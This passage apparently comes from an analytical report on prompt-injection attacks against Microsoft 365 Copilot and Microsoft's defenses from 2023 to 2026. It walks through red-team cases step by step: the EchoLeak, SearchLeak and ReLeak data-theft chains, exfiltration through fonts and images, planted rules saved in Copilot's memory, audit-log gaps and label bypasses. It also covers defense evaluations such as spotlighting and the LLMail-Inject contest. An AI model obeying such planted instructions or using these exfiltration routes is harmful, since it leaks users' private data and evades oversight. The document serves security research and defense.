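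The estimate of days of work for each email probably describes an outsider who has to research the victim from scratch. An intruder who can already read Kris's mailbox might write a good reply to Jane in ten minutes without AI. At that rate, 200 replies would take about 33 hours by hand. If the loop took 100 minutes, it would be about 20 times as fast. The advantage would be much smaller for an intruder who wanted to deceive only one person.

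Barracuda tested a similar attack in a controlled setting in 2026. Its red team took over an employee's account and used Copilot to work out who ran the company and to write to the chief executive in the employee's style. The chief executive clicked a link, which let the team take over that account too. The team then used Copilot to find a pending payment of $247,500 and draft a request that the finance staff send the money to a different bank account.

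The team also had Copilot create a mailbox rule that hid warnings about unusual logins, although Copilot could not do this by default in 2024. An assistant that can make such changes is more useful to an intruder than one that only answers questions.

Barracuda concluded that Copilot had not given the attackers new privileges but had greatly increased the speed and scale of the attack. This agrees with Misner and Bargury, but the evidence supports only the claim about privileges well. Barracuda reports that Copilot summarized the chief executive's financial emails within seconds, but not how long the same team would have needed without it. A fair comparison would give two groups of testers identical accounts, let only one group use Copilot, and time how long each took to find the payment.

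It was also unclear whether criminals were doing this. *Top Questions Security Teams Ask about Copilot for M365* (2024), published by Vectra AI, another security vendor, six weeks before the talk, says organizations were already seeing attackers use Copilot this way, but Bargury's demonstrations can't confirm that.

### Sensitivity labels that Copilot could lose

Misner's reply relied on monitoring, but Zenity had also found weaknesses in two of the systems companies use to protect and track their data. One is Microsoft's sensitivity labeling system, in which an employee or a program attaches a label such as "Confidential" to a file or email. Some labels encrypt the file so that only certain people can open it. Companies can also write data loss prevention (DLP) rules that use the labels, for example to stop people from emailing a confidential file to an outsider.

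Copilot creates a problem for this system because it copies information from labeled files into new text. To address this, Microsoft has the new text inherit the highest-priority label among the files Copilot used, according to the company's current documentation. A summary of one "General" file and one "Highly Confidential" file should therefore be labeled "Highly Confidential".

The Black Hat slides describe two limits of labels that exist even without an attack. Companies don't label everything, and Teams messages never have labels of their own. A company can label a whole team "Confidential", but Microsoft acknowledges that when Copilot summarizes messages from that team's channels, the summary doesn't display the label.

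The third limit was that the protection depended on which sources Copilot cited in its answer. If Copilot used a confidential file but did not cite it, the answer could appear without the file's label. Windows Central's *A former security architect demonstrates 15 different ways to break Copilot* reports that answers without these citations could bypass Microsoft's data protection. The slides list this as a "DLP bypass" from a compromised account.

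Lazzaro wrote instead that Copilot passed on information the user had no permission to view, which would be a much more serious flaw. In its list of demonstrations, Zenity says only that the attack got around DLP and labeling, and its slides don't show Copilot opening a file the user couldn't open. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot checks the user's permissions against a label's encryption before it uses a file, and a missing label on the answer would not undo that check.

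The loss of a label may have mattered less to an intruder than to an honest employee. The intruder could already read the confidential file and copy its contents from the screen. An employee who received an unlabeled summary might email it to a customer without realizing that it was confidential, and a DLP rule that looked for labels would miss it.

### Files missing from the audit log

The other weakness was that the audit log could omit the name of a file Copilot had used. The log's list of files, like the labels, depended on what Copilot cited.

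Black Hat's description said the talk would show how an attacker could take data out "without generating logs". This was slightly overstated, since the log still had an entry for the conversation, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. But because the name was missing, an investigator could see that someone had used Kris's account to talk to Copilot, but not that the conversation was about the payroll.

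Copilot's records also had more ordinary gaps in early 2024. According to Microsoft's *MC720180*, entries for questions about a meeting did not identify the recording until an update in March. In April, Office 365 for IT Pros (2024) found no entries for Copilot in Outlook and assumed this was an oversight that Microsoft would soon correct. Microsoft announced these changes to customers as improvements, but it handled the gap that Bargury had shown very differently.

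Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, came across the same gap in July 2025. He was not looking for a vulnerability. He was testing a product that relied on the audit log, and noticed that some files were missing from it. He then found that he could cause the problem deliberately. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives most of this timeline:

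| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 8, 2024 | Bargury gives his talk at Black Hat |
| July 4, 2025 | Korman finds the gap and reports it to MSRC |
| July 7 | MSRC says it is trying to reproduce the problem |
| July 10 | Korman sees that Copilot's behavior has already changed |
| August 2 | Microsoft tells him that the full fix will arrive on August 17 and that he can publish the next day |
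| August 14 | Microsoft tells him that it does not plan to inform customers |
| August 19 | His article appears |

After publishing, Korman learned that Bargury had found and disclosed the gap a year earlier, and he added a note crediting Bargury. The planned fix date was 374 days after Bargury's talk but only 44 days after Korman's report.

It is harder to say exactly what Microsoft knew in 2024. Thurrott reports that Bargury privately told the company about the flaws he found, and Schwartz reports that Microsoft's red team knew about his talks. It is unclear from these accounts whether he filed a separate report about the log. Microsoft may have treated it as one detail in a long presentation about stolen accounts, a subject on which Misner had said there was little new. Even so, the talk was public, and the company had a year to examine the problem.

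Korman's discovery is useful evidence because much of what Zenity reported about Copilot rests on its own demonstrations. Korman worked for a different company and saw the same failure, and Microsoft changed the product. He found the gap by accident, which means that records could also be incomplete at companies where nobody had attacked anything.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". It told Korman it would not issue a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalog of vulnerabilities. At first the company said it gave these numbers only to fixes that customers had to install. When Korman pointed out that this wasn't its published policy, it said the flaw's rating was too low for one. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) notes that Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services, even if customers didn't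 need to take any action. Korman accepted that the final explanation fit the policy, but he thought the policy was wrong.

Microsoft's fix could not show customers which of their old log records were incomplete, and heise online concluded that some past access could no longer be traced. A hospital that relies on the log to show who looked at patient data, or a company that uses it as evidence in a lawsuit, would want to know that a missing file name didn't prove that nobody had read the file. There is a reasonable case for not announcing every repair to a cloud service, since most customers have nothing left to do once Microsoft has fixed a flaw on its own servers, but that reasoning doesn't cover customers who rely on old records.

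Korman and Office 365 for IT Pros describe information missing from the logs. Neither reports an entry that named the wrong file or person, although heise online's headline says Copilot "falsified" the logs, which suggests false entries.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the log after the fix and found that it again listed the files Copilot had used, even when the answer did not cite them. This was a single test by one administrator, but it was independent of Microsoft and Korman. According to Microsoft, the current entries also include the sensitivity label of each file or other item Copilot used, and can record whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in it.

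In June 2026, Microsoft published guidance to help security teams reconstruct what an AI assistant did and which data it used (Microsoft, 2026). Investigators may still be unable to get a complete list of files from the audit log for Copilot conversations from before August 2025.

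## How Microsoft responded

Microsoft left the audit log incomplete for a year after Bargury's talk, but it had begun working on defenses against planted text well before the talk. Some of these defenses try to stop the model from following an attacker's instructions, while others limit what the attacker gains if the model does follow them.

### The controls in August 2024

Bargury's Black Hat slides number eight controls in Copilot:

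| Label on the slide | What it seems to mean |
|---|---|
| 1. Block direct file uploads | Users couldn't upload a file straight into the chat |
| 2. Deflect bad questions | Copilot avoided answering some questions |
| 3. Terminate conversation | Copilot could end a chat |
| 4. Sensitivity label inheritance | An answer took on the label of the files behind it |
| 5. Internet access limited to Bing | Copilot could search the web but not visit pages |
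| 6. No URLs or images | Copilot didn't display links or images that the model wrote |
| 7. Disengage | Unclear |
| 8. Trust no-one (not even yourself) | Unclear |

The last two appear in the part of the talk about overriding Copilot's instructions. "Disengage" may refer to Copilot's refusal to discuss its own rules. "Not even yourself" would fit the separate check that seemed to erase Copilot's answer when it began to print its system prompt.

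Zenity Labs counted ten mechanisms, which leaves two without a number. One may be the requirement that users choose their own plugins, which the slides mention elsewhere. The other could be the limit set by the user's file permissions, but this is guesswork.

Several of the eight measures did little against an attack emailed from outside. Blocking uploads and deflecting questions restrict the Copilot user, who is the victim in such an attack. The limits on web access and links helped more, since they left Zenity's researchers able to leak only one yes-or-no answer per click.

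### Spotlighting

Spotlighting is Microsoft's name for altering outside text so that a model can tell it apart from the user's request. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three versions in March 2024:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking repeats a marker throughout the text, for example in place of every space, so that "The invoice is due Friday" becomes "The^invoice^is^due^Friday".
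- Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as Base64, which the model decodes as it works.

In each version, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text.

The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, generated 1,000 documents for their test. Each contained an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. They had three OpenAI models, the newest a 2023 version of GPT-4, summarize the documents or answer questions about them. An attack succeeded only if it took over the whole reply. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

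| Defense | Successful attacks, summaries | Successful attacks, questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 50–60% | Not stated |
| Delimiting | About half as many | Not stated |
| Datamarking | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Encoding | 0.0% | 1.8% |

A warning in the system prompt, with the documents unchanged, made almost no difference to this model. Datamarking didn't lower the model's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them a lot because the model made decoding mistakes, so Hines and colleagues recommended it only for the most capable models, such as GPT-4.

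The test used an order to print one keyword, an obvious attack whose successes are easy to count. It gives little information about subtler attacks, such as the email that changed one university in Einstein's biography. The researchers also used the same documents throughout, whereas a real attacker would rewrite an email that failed.

They did consider how an attacker might adapt. Someone who learned the delimiters could imitate them to make the document seem to end early, which is what Sharbat tried with Copilot's labels a few months later. For this reason, they advised against delimiting. For datamarking, they suggested a new random marker for each request. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker guesses it with probability

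1/Nᵏ.

With five characters from a set of 30, that is one chance in 24.3 million.

The choice of encoding also matters, because ROT13 has a weakness that Base64 doesn't. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker could write instructions in ROT13, and the defense would turn them back into plain English.

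Hines and colleagues compared the underlying problem to early telephone networks, which sent control signals over the same line as callers' voices, so people who could imitate the tones made free calls. Telephone companies solved this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Current language models have no such channel, and spotlighting only makes instructions and data look more different.

Later tests let the attacker adapt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested spotlighting in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI assistants. The success rate was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but rose above 95% when a program kept rewriting the attacks in response to the results. People in a contest also found 265 successful attacks.

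Their description of spotlighting resembles delimiting, the version that Microsoft's researchers had advised against, so these results don't show that random datamarking is equally weak. But Google's experience with a similar defense is a reason to doubt datamarking too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes inserting a marker every eight characters, which worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's wording. If Microsoft's version works the same way, the model may not be recognizing outside text at all, and an attacker could look for wording that still works when broken up.

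### Prompt Shields

Prompt Shields is a classifier that checks text for two kinds of attack: a user's own attempt to override the model's rules, and instructions hidden in a document. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. An application that uses it must then handle any suspicious text, for example by blocking it.

Microsoft introduced Prompt Shields on March 28, 2024 (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*). It had already offered the tool's check on users' prompts under another name. Microsoft made Prompt Shields generally available on September 3 (Shao, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*), so the tool was still in preview on August 11, when Zenity reported that it had not stopped Zenity's email.

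The release made it easier for companies to add the tool to their own assistants, but it didn't show how well the tool worked. A contest that Microsoft announced three months later provided better evidence.

### A contest to attack an email assistant

Microsoft announced LLMail-Inject on December 6, 2024. Participants attacked a simulated email assistant, much as Rehberger and Zenity had attacked Copilot. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, explain how it worked:

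1. A participant writes an email to a simulated user, knowing which defense is in place.
2. The user makes a fixed request, such as a summary of the ten latest emails.
3. Software retrieves emails for the request. On the two harder levels, the participant has to write an email that the search will find.
4. The defense marks the emails or checks them for an attack.
5. The participant succeeds if the assistant sends a particular message to a particular address without the defense detecting the attack. On the hardest level, the message has to include a profit forecast from another email.

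Participants couldn't see the assistant's answers, but they could see which stages each attempt had passed, and failed attempts carried no penalty. The contest had 40 combinations of four levels, two models and five defenses. The main phase ran until February 3, 2025, and a second phase in March and April used stronger defenses. In total, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

The five defenses were spotlighting, Prompt Shields, a language model asked to identify attacks, TaskTracker, and a combination of the other four. TaskTracker, a Microsoft research tool, compares a model's internal activity before and after the model reads outside text to detect whether the text has changed the task.

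| Defense | Teams that beat it on the hardest level | Average attempts before a team's first success | Attacks detected in a later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not stated | Does not detect attacks |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 17% | Not stated | 99.8%, without spotlighting |

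The first column is for GPT-4o-mini, the harder of the two models to attack. The last column counts only main-phase emails that had made the assistant send a message.

Spotlighting in this contest used random delimiters and random datamarking, close to what Hines and colleagues had recommended. More than half the teams still beat it on the hardest level.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields performed worst in a contest that Microsoft itself ran, which makes the result more convincing than the same finding from a competitor. An updated version detected 68% of the main-phase attacks but only 49% of those from the second phase. One successful email read like a rushed note from a colleague who wanted a confirmation sent, which is hard for a classifier to detect from the text alone.

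A filter also has to avoid blocking genuine mail, so the contest organizers adjusted the classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless texts. At a rate of 5%, someone who receives 100 genuine emails a day would have five of them left out of Copilot's answers. The language model judge detected far more attacks and flagged none of the harmless sample emails, but it cost much more to run.

Fewer than 1% of the attempts in the main phase succeeded, but this rate overstates the strength of the defenses, because one team could fail hundreds of times and then find an email that worked. Still, the attackers faced a real difficulty, because wording forceful enough to control the model is apparently easier to detect. About 19% of the emails that a defense detected had made the assistant send a message, compared with 4% of undetected emails.

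Combining defenses helped most. Nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini in the second phase, but that phase used only the two easier levels. It also changed several defenses at once, so Abdelnabi and colleagues can't tell which improvement mattered.

In later tests on newer models without the added defenses, attacks from the contest worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and about 23% of the time on GPT-5. In a separate test, ten of 500 newly generated emails succeeded against GPT-5.2. These figures don't show how often an attack on Copilot would succeed, because the simulated assistant could send email without approval, which Copilot could not do by default in 2024.

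### What Copilot may send, do and read

Microsoft described its full approach to prompt injection in July 2025. It uses system prompts and spotlighting to prevent injections, and Prompt Shields to detect them. It also tries to design its products so that an injection that gets past these defenses does no harm. Programmers similarly add protections that keep attackers from using a memory bug to break into a computer.

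Blocking links and images works however the attacker words the email, but Microsoft wrote only that it blocked "certain untrusted links".

According to Microsoft's documentation on Copilot security, users must also approve privileged actions and actions that could change content or send it out, such as sending an email. This rule doesn't seem to cover the automatic searches that Rehberger wanted Microsoft to stop.

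Microsoft argues in the same documentation that an attacker can reach only what the user can reach, though that includes the user's whole mailbox, which a stranger couldn't otherwise open.

Administrators can also use Restricted SharePoint Search to limit the sites Copilot may draw on, and data loss prevention rules to keep it from summarizing files with certain labels. Both reduce what an attacker could steal, and limiting the sites could also exclude some poisoned files, but neither keeps a stranger's email out of the prompt.

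In 2026 Microsoft added two measures against prompt injection by email. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a rule that stops Copilot from using email from outside the company and a filter that quarantines emails containing injections before they reach the mailbox.

The rule doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, and it applies to emails that have already arrived. It would have stopped every email attack from outside described so far, as long as Copilot correctly identified the sender as external. But it has a serious drawback for a salesperson who wants summaries of customers' messages. It also wouldn't protect against Eve's sales report or an email from a colleague's stolen account.

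The filter keeps customers' messages available. According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), the filter looks for attempts to steal information, discover the assistant's tools or expose its system prompt. A message that merely gives a false account number for a supplier may not look like any of these. The filter comes only with Microsoft's more expensive security plans. As Office 365 for IT Pros points out, Copilot can also read shared mailboxes, so companies need licenses that cover those too.

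Copilot's memory needed its own protection because planted text saved there could affect later conversations. Microsoft (2026) explained in June that it filters text before saving it and checks whether each explicit change to the memory fits the user's request. The second check resembles Bargury's proposal because it examines Copilot's behavior. Microsoft also wrote that software outside the model should control access to the memory, because instructions to the model are not a reliable security boundary.

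### Severity ratings and bounties

Microsoft's ratings affect which reports it deals with first, and the current version reserves the highest ones for stolen data and privileged actions.

Microsoft explained in 2025 why an injection must affect security to count as a vulnerability. Any text in a prompt is there to influence the answer, so influence alone isn't enough. Otherwise, every email that affected a summary would count as an attack.

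The classification is sensible, but it makes false answers hard to rate. If Copilot gives an employee a criminal's account number, no data leaves the company and Copilot takes no action, because the employee makes the payment. The loss could still be larger than the harm from a stolen sales figure, and it's unclear how much weight the classification gives such a loss.

Microsoft's severity ratings also affect what customers learn. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number in 2025 but refused one for the audit log gap, eventually saying the gap's severity was too low.

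Microsoft has a bug bounty program that pays for some reports of AI flaws. By April 2024, Microsoft was directing people who found flaws in AI products to the program, and its Copilot documentation also directs them there. A bounty can encourage researchers to report a flaw privately. But if Microsoft judges reports by demonstrated harm, researchers also have a reason to build a complete attack before reporting. Rehberger built one after Microsoft closed his first report as low severity.

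### Filtering the text or limiting the damage

Filters can stop harm of any kind. A filter that catches a malicious email protects employees from a false account number as well as from data theft, while blocking links does nothing about the false number. Filters also don't restrict Copilot's features, and using several together can make an attacker's work much harder.

Rehberger and Bargury doubted that filters could ever be enough. One of Bargury's slides quotes Willison's 2022 remark that "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI". Bargury expected attackers to find new wording within hours. The contest suggests he was about right for a single classifier, since 89 attempts is not many for a motivated person. A good combination of filters would take longer to bypass.

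Attackers can now automate the search for wording that works. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents work on the attacks, sharing notes and their best attempts. The targets included four versions of Gemini and several models with downloadable weights. None fully resisted the strongest attackers, although some had scored very well against attacks written by people. More capable attackers succeeded more often.

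The researchers at Google DeepMind switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so they tested the models rather than Google's finished products. Their attacks also asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model may be less likely to refuse than theft. Still, a company that relies on its model to ignore planted text will have to keep improving that model as attackers get better tools.

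Some direct evidence supports controlling what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that none of 15,000 attacks leaked anything from a system that filtered the model's output. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds.

In that experiment, the user was the attacker, so the system could withhold protected information from them. Copilot can't withhold users' own mail, because they are entitled to see it. Instead, it has to control where the mail goes next by blocking links, images and anything else that contacts an outside server.

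Stopping Copilot from sending data to outside servers is difficult because attackers moved from images to links, and then to citations, a Teams address and a font. It is still more feasible than blocking every malicious instruction, because a company can list the ways its software contacts other servers and close most of them, but nobody can list every way to phrase an instruction.

The researchers had the better argument about data theft, and Microsoft largely agreed with them in its 2025 account. *EchoLeak* also supports them, since its timeline shows that the attackers got past Copilot's injection classifier in January 2025. But Microsoft still needs filters for false answers, even though they miss some attacks. The rule that keeps outside email out of Copilot is more reliable, for companies that can do without Copilot's help with that mail.

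### What the research caused

Many of these changes came after researchers had published or reported an attack, but that doesn't prove that the research caused them. The evidence varies a good deal:

| Change | Evidence that outside research contributed |
|---|---|
| Blocking outside images, 2023 | Strong. Microsoft says it acted in response to Rehberger's report. |
| Blocking links in Copilot, by July 2024 | Strong but incomplete. Microsoft opened a case on Rehberger's attack and told him it was working on a fix, but didn't explain what it changed. |
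| Spotlighting, March 2024 | Partial. The paper cites Greshake's attack on Bing Chat and Rehberger's on Bard as examples of the problem. The method extends earlier work by some of the same Microsoft researchers. |
| Prompt Shields, March 2024 | Timing only. |
| LLMail-Inject, December 2024 | Good. The paper cites Rehberger's attack on Copilot, and one organizer had co-written the paper by Greshake and colleagues. |
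| Audit log repair, August 2025 | Strong for Korman's report, weak for Bargury's talk a year earlier. |
| Memory protections, described in 2026 | Strong. Microsoft credits cases from Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. |
| Outside email rule and injection filter, 2026 | Timing only, though Bargury had asked for something similar in 2024. |

The LLMail-Inject paper also gives EchoLeak as a reason for choosing email, but Aim Labs found EchoLeak in January 2025, after the contest had begun, so it can justify the choice only in hindsight.

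In a post on April 11, 2024, Microsoft described an email that makes an assistant search the user's mail for messages about password resets and send them out through an image. Rehberger had reported a very similar attack on Copilot two months earlier. Microsoft didn't name him in the post or say that Copilot was vulnerable. It may have taken the example from his report, but he had also published a similar attack on ChatGPT in 2023, and Microsoft's own staff could have thought of it.

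The same uncertainty applies to Zenity's method of leaking one bit through a choice of web pages. In its 2025 account, Microsoft warns that planted text could leak a single bit by using a tool or not using it, but doesn't mention Zenity. Security engineers have long known about such hidden channels. But Zenity said it was working with Microsoft on fixes, so it probably had some influence even where Microsoft doesn't acknowledge it.

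Microsoft might also have found some of the flaws without independent researchers. According to its Copilot documentation, it did its own testing and hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot, then fixed what Casaba found. But its own testing didn't lead it to fix the audit log before Korman's report.

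## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predicted

The table compares the main demonstrations from 2023 and 2024:

| Case | Attacker's starting access | Entry | What the victim did | Exit or harm | Known fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat image, 2023 | None | Web page | Chatted with the page open | Data in an image address | Microsoft blocked outside images in June 2023 |
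| Einstein email, early 2024 | None | Email | Asked about the email | False or refused answer | None |
| ASCII smuggling, 2024 | None | Email or shared document | Asked about it, then clicked a link | Data in the link's address | Copilot apparently stopped displaying such links by July 2024 |
| False chief executive, August 2024 | Account in the company | Shared file | Asked a question on the subject | False answer | None |
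| ConfusedPilot, August 2024 | Account in the company | Shared file | Asked a question on the subject | False or refused answer, missing citation | None |
| Supplier's bank details, August 2024 | None | Email | Asked for the details, then paid | Money sent to the attacker | None |
| Phishing citation, August 2024 | None | Email | Asked for a Microsoft site, then clicked | Visit to a fake site | None |
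| Earnings question, August 2024 | None | Email | Asked for a summary, then clicked | One bit, through the choice of web page | None |
| LOLCopilot, August 2024 | Hijacked account | The attacker's own questions | Nothing | Data on the attacker's screen, phishing emails | Only the audit log, in August 2025 |

Zenity said it was working with Microsoft on fixes, so Microsoft may have blocked some of these emails without announcing it. But in the two cases where planted text clearly stopped working as an attack, Microsoft had blocked the route by which data could leave. Text from strangers could still reach the prompt, and the model still followed some of it.

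The cases differ most in what the attacker needed from the victim. An attacker who wanted Microsoft 365 Copilot to give a false answer needed the victim only to ask an ordinary question. Every outsider who got data out of Copilot also needed a click from the victim.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a test for whether an attacker can use an AI system to steal data. The system is in danger if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. These three conditions resemble entry, control and exit, but they describe the system instead of the attack. A company can apply the test without knowing whether a particular malicious email would work, because Willison assumes that one eventually will.

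The thefts in the table fit the test well. Rehberger's attack used all three abilities, and it stopped working when Copilot lost the link, even though planted text could still start searches. The earnings question also fits, though it leaked only one bit of information.

In five of the nine cases, however, Copilot sent no company data out. These cases don't contradict Willison's test, which is only about theft, but a company that used it as a complete safety check would miss them. Even if Microsoft had closed every route for sending data out in August 2024, the attacker could still have made Copilot give an employee the wrong account number. That attack needed only untrusted content and an employee who believed the answer. The false announcement about Microsoft's chief executive came from a colleague, so "untrusted content" has to include text from inside the company.

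The test doesn't cover LOLCopilot, because an intruder who controls the account can type questions without planting anything.

Willison observes that companies almost always fixed such thefts by blocking the route by which data left. Embrace The Red explains that Copilot exists to read private data, and that mail and shared files bring in untrusted content by default, so external communication is the only one of the three conditions that Microsoft can realistically restrict. Microsoft's 2026 rule that keeps outside email away from Copilot is a partial exception, because it removes much of the untrusted content for companies that use it.

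### EchoLeak in 2025

EchoLeak, which has the CVE number CVE-2025-32711, needed no click. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The details became public on June 11. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the finders' own account:

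1. The attacker sends an employee a long email with many sections. Each has a heading on something employees often ask about, such as leave or onboarding, followed by the same instructions.
2. The instructions seem to address the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets them through.
3. The employee asks Copilot about one of these subjects, and Copilot retrieves the email.
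4. The model picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt and writes it into an image address. Copilot's filter removed outside images written in the usual Markdown form, but not in a less common form that gives the address separately.
5. The browser loads the image from a Teams address, which Copilot's CSP allows. The Teams service then fetches a second address contained in the first. This one belongs to the attacker and includes the stolen text.

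To get data out, Aim Labs first used a link that the victim had to click, then tried a SharePoint address that worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation, and finally found the Teams address.

EchoLeak could take anything already in the prompt, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had retrieved to answer the user's question. In Ravia's account, the email doesn't start a search of its own. EchoLeak was therefore less selective than Rehberger's attack, which could search for a particular email, though EchoLeak didn't require a click.

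Most parts of EchoLeak were familiar by the end of 2024. Rehberger and Zenity had both used email from outside the target organization. Sharbat had put an expected question at the top of a file, and EchoLeak did something similar for many subjects at once. Data had left Bing Chat in an image address in 2023. EchoLeak stopped Copilot from citing the email by giving compliance as a reason, much as Eve in ConfusedPilot had given privacy. Like EchoLeak, Rehberger's attack on Google Bard had passed data through a trusted company's server.

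EchoLeak added a working zero-click way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, past its classifier, link and image filter, and content security policy. Ravia says that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at the malicious text or could extract only very limited data. The Copilot cases fit this description. Rehberger's victim asked about the planted document, and Zenity's email, which Copilot retrieved without the user pointing to it, leaked one bit of information.

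Ravia also proposes a new term, "LLM scope violation", for cases where untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak an extension of attacks already seen in a dozen products and saw no need for the term. He has a good case, since the existing term "confused deputy" covers most of these cases. Aim also had a commercial reason to present the problem as new, because it offered a defense designed for that problem. But EchoLeak's engineering was a real advance, and it removed the victim's last chance to notice the attack.

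Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

### The same parts in 2026

Attackers kept finding exits after EchoLeak. Microsoft finished fixing these attacks in 2026:

| Attack | Entry | Click needed | Exit | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
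| CVE-2026-24299 | Shared document | No | Font address | March 5 |
| CVE-2026-26133 | Email from outside | Yes | Link in an email summary | March 11 |
| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 | Link that opened Copilot's search page | Yes | Image address, passed on by Bing | By June 15 |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | Email from outside | No | Image address, link to a saved file, or code | September 17, November 11 and November 15 |

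Rehberger's attack with a Word document and a font, CVE-2026-24299, depended on a feature he noticed in the fall of 2025 that let Copilot display a small web page inside the chat. According to Embrace The Red, Copilot removed ordinary images from these pages, but a page's style sheet, which controls its appearance, could still load files from elsewhere. The CSP was stricter about images than about fonts, so Rehberger had the page request a font from his own server, with the stolen email in the address. Copilot showed the page's code by default, and the browser would request the font only if someone switched to the preview, so Rehberger included an instruction in the planted text for Copilot to open it.

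The list of permitted sites also varied between apps that contained Copilot, and some entries seemed to belong to test systems or individual employees. Weichselbaum and colleagues had found similar neglect across the web in 2016. Rehberger waited 20 weeks for the fix, about as long as he had waited in 2024.

He also made the theft last beyond one conversation:

1. The user uploads another biography of Einstein and asks for a summary.
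2. Copilot gives a normal summary, then asks whether it was helpful.
3. The user says yes or no. Either answer triggers a planted instruction, and Copilot saves a new rule in its memory.
4. In any later conversation, when the user mentions a password or code, Copilot follows the rule and puts the secret in a font address.

The attack was more reliable when it waited for the user's reply, because Copilot was then more likely to act. The only visible sign was a small notice that Copilot had updated its memory. As of April 2026, according to Microsoft's documentation, memory changes left no entries in the audit log. Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed on December 6, 2025, three months before it finished blocking the use of fonts to send data out.

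CVE-2026-26133 covers the false security alerts that Permiso made Copilot produce. In some tests, the planted email also made Copilot look up recent Teams messages and put them into the link in the alert. This closely resembles Rehberger's theft of sales figures two years earlier. Permiso says theft was not guaranteed, since it depended on the app, the company's other protections and the user clicking the link. Microsoft found that the way some apps handled links had contributed to the problem. Links had apparently disappeared from Copilot's answers by mid-2024, but in early 2026 a link could still carry internal messages in at least some versions.

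In SearchLeak, which Varonis found, the attacker's instructions instead reached Copilot through a link (Taler, 2026). The address of Copilot's search page could contain a question, and Copilot treated any text there as a prompt. When a victim clicked the attacker's link, Copilot received the instructions as if the victim had typed them. The attacker didn't have to guess what the victim would ask or get a document into Copilot's search results. Defenses that mark retrieved text as untrusted would presumably not have helped, because the instructions weren't in a retrieved document.

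Copilot then searched the mailbox and put an email's title into an image address. Its filter made such images harmless only after the answer was complete, but the browser requested the image while the text was still appearing. The request went to Bing, which the content security policy (CSP) allowed, and Bing's servers passed the data on by fetching an image from the attacker's site.

Microsoft assigned the CVE number on June 4, according to The Next Web, and rated the flaw critical. But The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it a numerical score of only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Ravia's account of EchoLeak, published a year earlier, included Copilot's list of permitted image sites, and Bing was on it.

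On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs, the former Aim team, published three more zero-click attacks. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. The attacks worked when the victim asked Copilot something that retrieved the malicious email, even if the victim had never opened it. One attack again sent data out through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), so attackers could still use Bing after SearchLeak was fixed. Another used Copilot's isolated environment for running code. According to Copilot's documentation, this environment blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes.

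*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They work for a company that sells protection, but the record supports them on entry and control. The record on exits is more mixed, since Microsoft closed each one but new features, such as page previews, opened others.

### Which predictions held

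Greshake and colleagues correctly predicted in 2023 that assistants that read email would be targets. They also got a mock assistant to pick up old instructions from its memory in a new session, and Rehberger did the same with the real Copilot more than two years later. Their prediction of a worm has come true only in part. Måløy's planted text could spread from one Word document to another, but only when people reused the documents, and none of the Copilot attacks in either table spread itself by email.

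Rehberger objected in January 2024 that a minor flaw could become serious as part of a chain, and that objection has held up well. Taler writes that each of SearchLeak's three weaknesses might seem manageable alone, and that the attack needed all of them.

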